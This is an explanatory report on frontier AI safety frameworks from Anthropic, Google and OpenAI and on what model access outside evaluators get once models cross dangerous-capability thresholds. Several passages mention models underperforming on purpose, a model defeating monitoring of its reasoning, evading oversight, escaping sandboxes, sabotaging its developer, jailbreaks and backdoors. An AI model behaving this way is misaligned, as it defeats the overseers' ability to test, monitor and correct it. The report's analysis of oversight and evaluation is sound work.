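# What frontier safety frameworks leave open to outside researchers once AI models cross dangerous capability thresholds

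## What happens when a model crosses a capability threshold, and what counts as outside access?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy that ties stronger protections to defined levels of dangerous capability. Frontier models are the most capable of the day, the ones that might help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reworked its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. All three belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member had such a policy by February 2026.

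The protections are meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, terrorists and hostile states. They also hinder researchers, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour often requires the same access a thief or bomb-maker would want.

### Why developers set thresholds

Companies set a capability threshold in advance, test their models against it, and add protections when a model reaches it. Protections cost money and slow research, so a developer that applied the strictest ones to every model would get little done. Adding them only after a disaster would be too late.

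Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a critical capability level (CCL) as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to do so. A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift" (help beyond what they could get without generative AI) to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

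OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

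Determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is harder than defining the threshold. Google runs early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold below each CCL so that it has some warning before a model reaches the CCL. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes testing the model on two sets of difficult hacking problems. It solved 11 of the 12 problems in the older set and none of the 13 in the newer set from end to end. Google concluded that the model had met the cyber alert threshold but had not reached the CCL.

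The last step in that chain is the company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Security and deployment safeguards

Crossing a threshold brings in two kinds of protection. The first is security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, so the other safeguards do not work on a stolen copy. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) required several people to authorise access to the weights, for a limited time and with a hardware key. The plans also included fake weights as bait for intruders, and tools that let even Anthropic's own researchers work without touching the weights directly.

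Developers often describe the strength of this protection on a scale that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can stop most professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts, and at SL3 it can stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should hold against the standard operations of the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 against their top-priority operations.

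Google recommends "SL2+" for its CCLs on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google added this level to the scale itself, and it consists of SL2 plus measures such as background checks and simulated attacks to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams. However, it adopts RAND's goals but not RAND's list of concrete measures. An outsider who reads that a company works at SL3 therefore learns which attackers it aims to stop, but rather little about the protections it uses.

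Deployment safeguards deal with people who use the model as the developer offers it. Anthropic planned four layers for ASL-3:

- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the type of user;
- classifier guards, separate models that screen questions and answers as they pass and can stop an answer midway;
- slower monitoring, which examines suspicious conversations more closely afterwards;
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, the tricks by which users talk a model out of its refusals.

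A company can lift a classifier guard for one account and restore it the next day, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights. Companies are therefore likely to be far more willing to relax deployment safeguards for outsiders they trust than to loosen security for anybody.

### The crossings so far

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, including trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic acted as a precaution because it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, though it had not shown that the model did. OpenAI also acted as a precaution when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and, seven months later, GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

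Gemini models have reached several alert thresholds, but Google has not declared any of them to be at a CCL. It came closest in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's central finding, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its CCLs for cyberattacks and for biological information. The finding also covers a lower "tracked" level for stealth, the ability to evade human oversight. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' published documents.

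| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3, chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out; applied ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | CCL, cyber | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | CCLs, cyber and weapons | Both alert thresholds met; weapons CCL first uncertain, later ruled out |
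| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | CCL, cyber | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | CCL, cyber | Alert threshold met, CCL not reached |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cyber | OpenAI's first model at Critical |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | CCLs, cyber and biology | Could not rule out that it was approaching them |

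The rows are not directly comparable. Anthropic and Google started from nearly the same finding with Opus 4 and Deep Think, that they could not exclude the dangerous level, but Google's later analysis did exclude it. The criteria also change. Deep Think met Google's alert threshold for weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks. In the meantime, Google had revised its framework to weigh real-world harm more than capability alone. That may well be the better measure, but it means that a model can improve and still fall below the threshold. thezvi notes that all three companies are moving towards such overall judgements, and thinks these work only where the company has a strong safety culture. He has found the decisions reasonable so far, but says that nobody is willing to commit to anything.

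### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

"Access" can mean anything from a monthly subscription to a copy of the model. The most limited form is ordinary public use, through an app or an API (an interface by which other software calls the model). It lets researchers study how the product behaves as sold and how easily a determined user can jailbreak it, but it is a poor way to measure danger. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and that query limits may prevent statistically significant results.

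Researchers can measure a model's underlying abilities if the company relaxes the classifier guards or supplies a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. They can then compare results with and without the safeguards to see how much the safeguards contribute.

Many models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Seeing these steps also lets an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to do it or underperforms on purpose. This evidence has limits, because thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks.

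Fine-tuning is further training on data the researcher chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, which gives a firmer upper bound on what the model can do, and it shows what a customer or someone who stole the model could turn it into. Companies can also give researchers access to log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a researcher who sees only the answers needs thousands of attempts to notice, but can estimate the chance from far fewer with the scores.

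A still deeper level of access includes activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works on an input, and gradients, which indicate how a small change to those numbers would alter the output. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, depend on both. They can use them to look for internal signs of deception or deliberate underperformance, or to alter the model's internal state and bring out behaviour that no prompt would reveal. However, an outsider could use the same data to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site.

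A copy of the weights gives a researcher all of this access at once, with no query limits or monitoring. It also makes ordinary scientific replication possible, since another laboratory can repeat an experiment years later on the identical model. But once the weights are handed over, no safeguard can protect the model again, which is the outcome the security measures exist to prevent.

Models that a company uses only internally do not fit neatly on this ladder. To study them, a researcher needs the model along with logs of what it did, incident reports, and the results of the company's own tests. These records would let outsiders study how a model behaves over weeks of real work for its developer and whether the developer's monitoring catches misbehavior, neither of which can be learned from testing the public product.

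### Charnock and Casper's three access levels

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to fill that gap. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, each of which a company can grant or withhold independently.

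Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and sees answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals and fine-tuning. White-box access adds full activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator define the training goal for fine-tuning. Information access covers the training data, how the model will be deployed, the company's internal test results and its safety measures. Three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine these dimensions, and each level includes everything in the one before.

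| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: early and helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifier guards on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the classifier guards' responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to the classifier guards |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), list of safety measures, assertions about internal tests | How the company ran its internal tests, settings and tools in use | Full internal reports and transcripts, make-up of the training data, staff access rules |
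| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The paper acknowledges that the match with the EU Code is its own interpretation and that others could read it differently. It also relies on what companies had made public, so the private arrangements may be better or worse. The levels are still useful for measuring access, and companies often fall short of the lowest one, AL1. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the time in AL1. When METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated an OpenAI model, the only information it received about OpenAI's internal results was an assurance that they did not contradict its own. White-box methods are at the top of the scale, and no outside evaluator had tried them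 on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026.

One kind of access cannot make up for another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which is very hard to find from the outside even with the complete training data. Deep access is also little help to an evaluator who has only three days to use it.

None of the levels lets evaluators take away a copy of the weights, and all of them assume that evaluators have an agreement with the company. Even AL1 includes helpful-only versions and the ability to turn classifier guards on or off, which ordinary customers don't get.

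### Four kinds of outsider

Who gets access matters as much as how deep the access is. Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had some of the deepest access on record. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their classifier guards, with details of their design and known weaknesses, so they could look for vulnerabilities. The US government also runs a voluntary process for access to models before release, and Google took part with Argon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

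Contracted evaluators are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test a model under an agreement with its developer, whether or not they are paid. Google says that it chooses the groups it works with, that they define their own methods, and that their findings inform its decision on whether a model has reached a CCL. Such an evaluator can be quite independent in its methods and still depend on the company to invite it back.

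Vetted professionals get a model with fewer safeguards because their work requires it. Google is giving trusted cyber defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, Help Net Security reports. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. This access is for using the model rather than studying it, so a defender who finds a flaw in hospital software with Argon's help learns about the software.

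Academics without a contract are the group whose position above the thresholds is least clear. They have the public product, with the same safeguards as everybody else, and sometimes a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting ways around the safeguards. They cannot count on a model staying available long enough to repeat an experiment on it. But the company did not select them, and they need no permission to publish an unwelcome result.

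## What does Anthropic's policy leave open to outsiders under ASL-3 protections?

Anthropic's policy has no section on outside researchers, so they have to infer what it leaves open to them from clauses written for customers, security staff and auditors. The two relevant versions are 2.2 and 3.4. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the month in which the company first applied its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The latest amendment, version 3.4, is dated 8 July 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated it as current in mid-November.

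### The trusted-user clause

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the ASL-3 protections consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard. A model needed both if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

One of the deployment standard's seven criteria would, on its own, have shut out a good deal of safety research. It required Anthropic to red-team the model, which means having skilled people attack its safeguards, and then to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help towards a catastrophe from any generally accessible system. A helpful-only model, the kind researchers need to measure underlying abilities, fails that test because it answers harmful requests.

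The criterion on trusted users offers a way around this. Anthropic had to set criteria for when it might share "a version of the model with reduced safeguards" with trusted users, and to show that other controls would give "equivalent levels of assurance". It suggested vetting the users, securing their access, monitoring them, keeping logs and planning for incidents. The idea dates from version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024. According to the changelog entry from that time, systems open to the general public must pass intensive red-teaming, while "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users" require a combination of access controls and monitoring instead.

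The policy's main opening for researchers is its separate standard for trusted users. Anthropic must show that a model offered to the general public will not help a dangerous stranger. If the user is trusted, the company must instead show that it knows who they are, can monitor what they do and can intervene. A researcher can satisfy these conditions with a name, an institution and a secure place to work, even when using a helpful-only model, which can never meet the public standard.

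The clause permits Anthropic to share a model but does not require it to. Anthropic sets the criteria and decides who meets them, and it has not promised to publish them, answer applications or explain refusals. "Safety testing" appears only in the changelog, so a safety researcher must qualify under the clause as a trusted user like any other. The requirement for equivalent assurance probably favours a government institute with a secure site over a doctoral student with a laptop. Monitoring is another drawback, because a researcher who wants to check Anthropic's claims must let Anthropic monitor that work.

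The clause also belongs to the deployment standard alone. No clause in the security standard lets a trusted outsider hold the weights.

Version 2.2 had a separate threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. It did not need the ASL-3 deployment standard, so that threshold did not require Anthropic to put the model behind classifier guards. How much the policy hindered outsiders therefore depended on which threshold a model had crossed.

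Other passages in version 2.2 gave particular outsiders a smaller role, but offered nothing to university researchers. Anthropic promised to seek input from external experts on its assessments and to take account of outside evaluations "when available". It treated its list of the specific weapons-related abilities that worried it as sensitive, but planned to share the list with bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. If it held a model back from public release, it expected to give the evaluation details to a US government body instead of publishing them.

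### Weights and insiders

The binding text on model weights is quite general. Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal them, and it expected to meet that standard through encryption, physical security, and measures to minimise and monitor access. The details come from the October 2024 plans, which Anthropic described as non-binding.

Under those plans, employees could access the weights only temporarily, with colleagues' approval and only the permissions they need. Anthropic also planned to compartmentalize its secrets, so that access to one asset would not give access to the others. Most researchers would work through tools that never expose the weights.

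An outside interpretability researcher would need a similar tool that runs the model on Anthropic's machines and returns activations or gradients while the weights stay there. Anthropic planned its tools for employees and did not promise to extend them to anyone else, but the policy does not forbid doing so.

Giving outsiders a copy of a model is harder, because both halves of the standard required Anthropic to document how the model would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment. Anthropic presumably had in mind the cloud companies that host Claude. But by the same reasoning, a university cluster that held the weights would have to withstand organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10% of its own employees to meet the standard, and few universities could match that effort for one research project.

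Version 2.2 differed from its predecessor mainly in a footnote about insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its security had to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered theft by "basic" insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it.

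In the changelog, Anthropic gives different reasons for each threshold. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (one trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause this than theft. On that view, the few employees who could steal the weights add little to the risk. For automated research, it feared that an AI system would sabotage its developer from within, which could happen without any theft.

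The argument about weapons is weaker than the one about sabotage. A single insider who posted the weights online would give many people an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. Its argument therefore depends on such a leak being unlikely, but Anthropic gives no estimate of the likelihood in the changelog. The timing was also convenient, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to comply.

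The exclusion does not give outsiders access, but it affects how Anthropic would have to treat a visiting researcher. One who could request time on the machines that process the weights would belong to the group that Anthropic does not claim ASL-3 security can stop, so Anthropic would have to rely on having chosen the right person. A visitor who used only a protected tool might count as a basic insider, depending on whether running a tool on such a machine counts as access to the machine, which the footnote does not specify.

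### From lists of controls to arguments

The first versions of the policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left most of ASL-4 and above to be defined later. Anthropic dropped that plan in version 3.0, after finding the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished.

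Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

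The ASL-3 protections are among the company's own plans. Anthropic will "maintain or improve" them, and they include classifier guards at least as robust as its original ones, exemptions from those guards for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. The rewritten policy still includes the exemptions, but only as part of a description of current practice. Anthropic no longer commits to setting criteria for them or showing equivalent assurance. It is therefore free to admit an outsider on looser terms, provided the protections as a whole stay as strong. It could also withdraw every exemption and still keep its commitment, since fewer exemptions would make the protections stronger, so researchers have no guaranteed access.

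Anthropic calls lists of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of capability. It now specifies what a developer should be able to argue, and against which attackers the argument should hold. For example, the chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case with eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

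Outsiders can dispute a published argument more easily than a security control they cannot see. But a list can be checked item by item, while an argument leaves the company to judge whether its own reasoning is convincing. Critics also object that Anthropic dropped some commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin charges that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral promise to slow or stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

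### What changes at the higher thresholds

Version 3.4 has four thresholds, each with a plan and a recommendation.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain no significant help, through use or theft; precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
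| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses; policy advice to governments | The same argument for well-resourced groups; security roughly at SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
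| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger internal red-teaming, reviewed risk reports | The same argument even for users backed by leading states; security roughly at SL4; protection against the most privileged insiders |

A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons when it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence now stops most groups. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, the team could design and deploy a weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19 without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.

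For outsiders, the practical change at this threshold would be wider screening. Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more uses, which would probably block more legitimate biology work and require more biologists to ask for an exemption. Anthropic does not promise stronger security for the model weights at this threshold. SL4, the security level aimed at state hackers, appears only in the recommendation, as a rough guide that depends on which attackers remain outside a credible safety regime.

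Anthropic has changed SL4 security from a requirement to a recommendation for models that reach its automated research threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy required at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.4 lists SL4 as a recommendation for the industry and commits Anthropic itself to "moonshot" research projects on security.

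That column also brings insiders back into scope. Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access should be unable to get significant help towards causing a catastrophe, and it explicitly extends the restrictions to the chief executive. If a developer followed this advice, a visiting researcher would face the same compartments and monitoring as everybody else. This might make deep access easier to justify, because security would no longer depend on trusting each individual.

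Anthropic has begun tightening access for its own staff. Since version 3.4 of its policy, it has had to show the full, unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance received it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments.

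### External review, step by step

Anthropic promises outsiders something specific in only one passage of its policy, in Section 3.6 of version 3.4. The passage concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

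Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review of these reports, and calls the practice an experiment. It is firmly obliged to get that review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

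Anthropic decides on the first condition itself. The second is up to the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy), the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Employees who see the unredacted report can object if they think the public version hides too much.

The Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, whether or not the conditions hold. It gained this power in April 2026, with version 3.2. Anthropic may conduct such a review in private, so the public might never see the result.

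Anthropic then selects the reviewers, in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewers must have significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and understand how such tests can give misleading results. Their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting line must also have no financial interest in Anthropic, and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.

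Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid. For example, it suggests excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with AI companies. This would rule out some commercial evaluators. It is less clear whether this would exclude METR, which, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but gets access to AI companies' models and uses them for free.

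The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It may divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section. Anthropic may redact the reviewers' copies only to remove what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to preserve its legal rights, and it states that sensitivity alone is not a reason. It expects to spend "some time" on follow-up questions.

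The written review covers whether the report contains enough information, how sound the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. It also covers whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements. Reviewers must keep confidential information to themselves, including a model's architecture, cost and size. They are otherwise free to publish criticism, even of how Anthropic treated them.

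Anthropic does not promise these reviewers access to a model. They can assess how the company reasons from its test results, but they cannot rerun a test, try a different prompt or check whether the model behaves as described. By Charnock and colleagues' access levels, a reviewer under section 3.6 gets unusually full information but less model access than the lowest level provides.

### The rules in practice

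Anthropic invited outside reviews before its rules required them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a review for METR that comes close to what the policy promises. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a veto would be hard to reconcile with the freedom to publish set out in section 3.6. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

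METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and on extensive other data from inside the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, while the threshold requires a doubling. The public report gave only "less than a factor of 2". The extra data enabled METR to contest Anthropic's conclusion on a question that readers of the public version had almost no information to assess.

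In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI research. The second concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger METR was measuring. But McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the people who decide whether a risk report counts as significantly redacted.

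It is now unclear whether the obligation to commission a review has begun. Zinner reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain.

The two statements can both be true because there are two ways to cross the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to that. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The company based its determination on what it expects from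 future models and on its overall rate of progress.

However, the duty to commission a review applies to a report that covers a highly capable *model*, so on a literal reading, a determination about future models doesn't trigger it. By contrast, a summary table elsewhere in the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans at this threshold and doesn't mention redactions. According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made in other sections, so section 3.6 probably governs. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

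Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read the evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her view, based on METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her view had no effect under the policy, because only Anthropic's own conclusion counts.

Anthropic can also move the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research while overall progress stays constant or slows. This is fairly reasonable, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. But each revision also changes when Anthropic must let outsiders in to review. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company is considering another update,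 intended to preserve human control over frontier model development.

### What the text leaves out

Version 2.2 of the policy is more informative about fine-tuning than the current version, 3.4. In version 2.2, a footnote to the red-teaming criterion warned that the tests might be impossible to pass if Anthropic released the weights or gave "untrusted users" unmoderated fine-tuning access. This left open moderated fine-tuning and fine-tuning by people Anthropic trusts. Under the ASL-2 rules, moderation meant that Anthropic filtered customers' training data for harmful material and then tested whether the model's safety training had survived. It turned these checks off only for extremely low-risk uses that involved its own personnel. Version 3.4 has no rule on customer fine-tuning. Its recommendations mention the unauthorised modification of models, but that phrase would not cover a researcher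 with permission.

The policy does not mention white-box access for outsiders. Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its own alignment assessments, and its reviewers will read about the findings. The policy also does not mention embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and have much deeper access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes embedding them as a voluntary commitment that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time.

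The policy gives academics no specific role. A university group could qualify as an external reviewer, since it may well have the expertise and no financial tie to Anthropic, but Anthropic has to appoint only one reviewer. Researchers without an invitation have only the bug bounty. For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to make its internal red-teaming better than the bounty's participants combined.

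Anthropic has already met an early version of that goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers and compared its results with those of the bounties run between April and September. It judged this early goal complete on 6 October. The bounty is still one of the protections Anthropic promises to maintain or improve, but the company now needs participants' findings less.

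## What does OpenAI's framework leave open at High and at Critical?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the role of outsiders in a short section on transparency and external participation. The section describes three ways to involve them, and OpenAI decides whether to use each one. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must do more to guard against theft and misuse, but it does not have to let outside researchers test the model.

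The main text is still version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 but appears not to have published it by the start of December. When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it linked to the April 2025 version.

### Which abilities the framework covers

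Version 2 concerns "severe harm", which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
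- Severe: a plausible scenario in the area reaches the scale given above.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet the framework's criteria for tracked categories. OpenAI dropped persuasion in version 2 and now handles it through its product rules. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

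The other research categories include sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, and the ability to undermine safeguards. Outside safety researchers work a good deal on both. Neither has its own High or Critical level, so a model that became very good at deceiving its testers would not cross a threshold for that reason alone.

OpenAI makes its firmest promise to work with outsiders on the research categories. It "will" develop threat models and ways of measuring these categories, both internally and with external experts, and will share summaries with the public where feasible. Its language about the three tracked categories, which have the thresholds, is much more conditional.

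### What High and Critical require

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
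| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI's framework broadly requires safeguards before deployment at High and also during development at Critical, as its usual summary says, but some requirements at High apply earlier. OpenAI must have "appropriate security controls" while it develops a High model. Before it uses a model that is High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale, it must also have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, because a model that could escape its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or evade monitoring would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk.

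*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that this rule applies only to cybersecurity. For self-improvement, High requires only security controls. A researcher studying a model that was High in self-improvement alone would therefore face no new filters on the public product, much as under Anthropic's old threshold for automated research.

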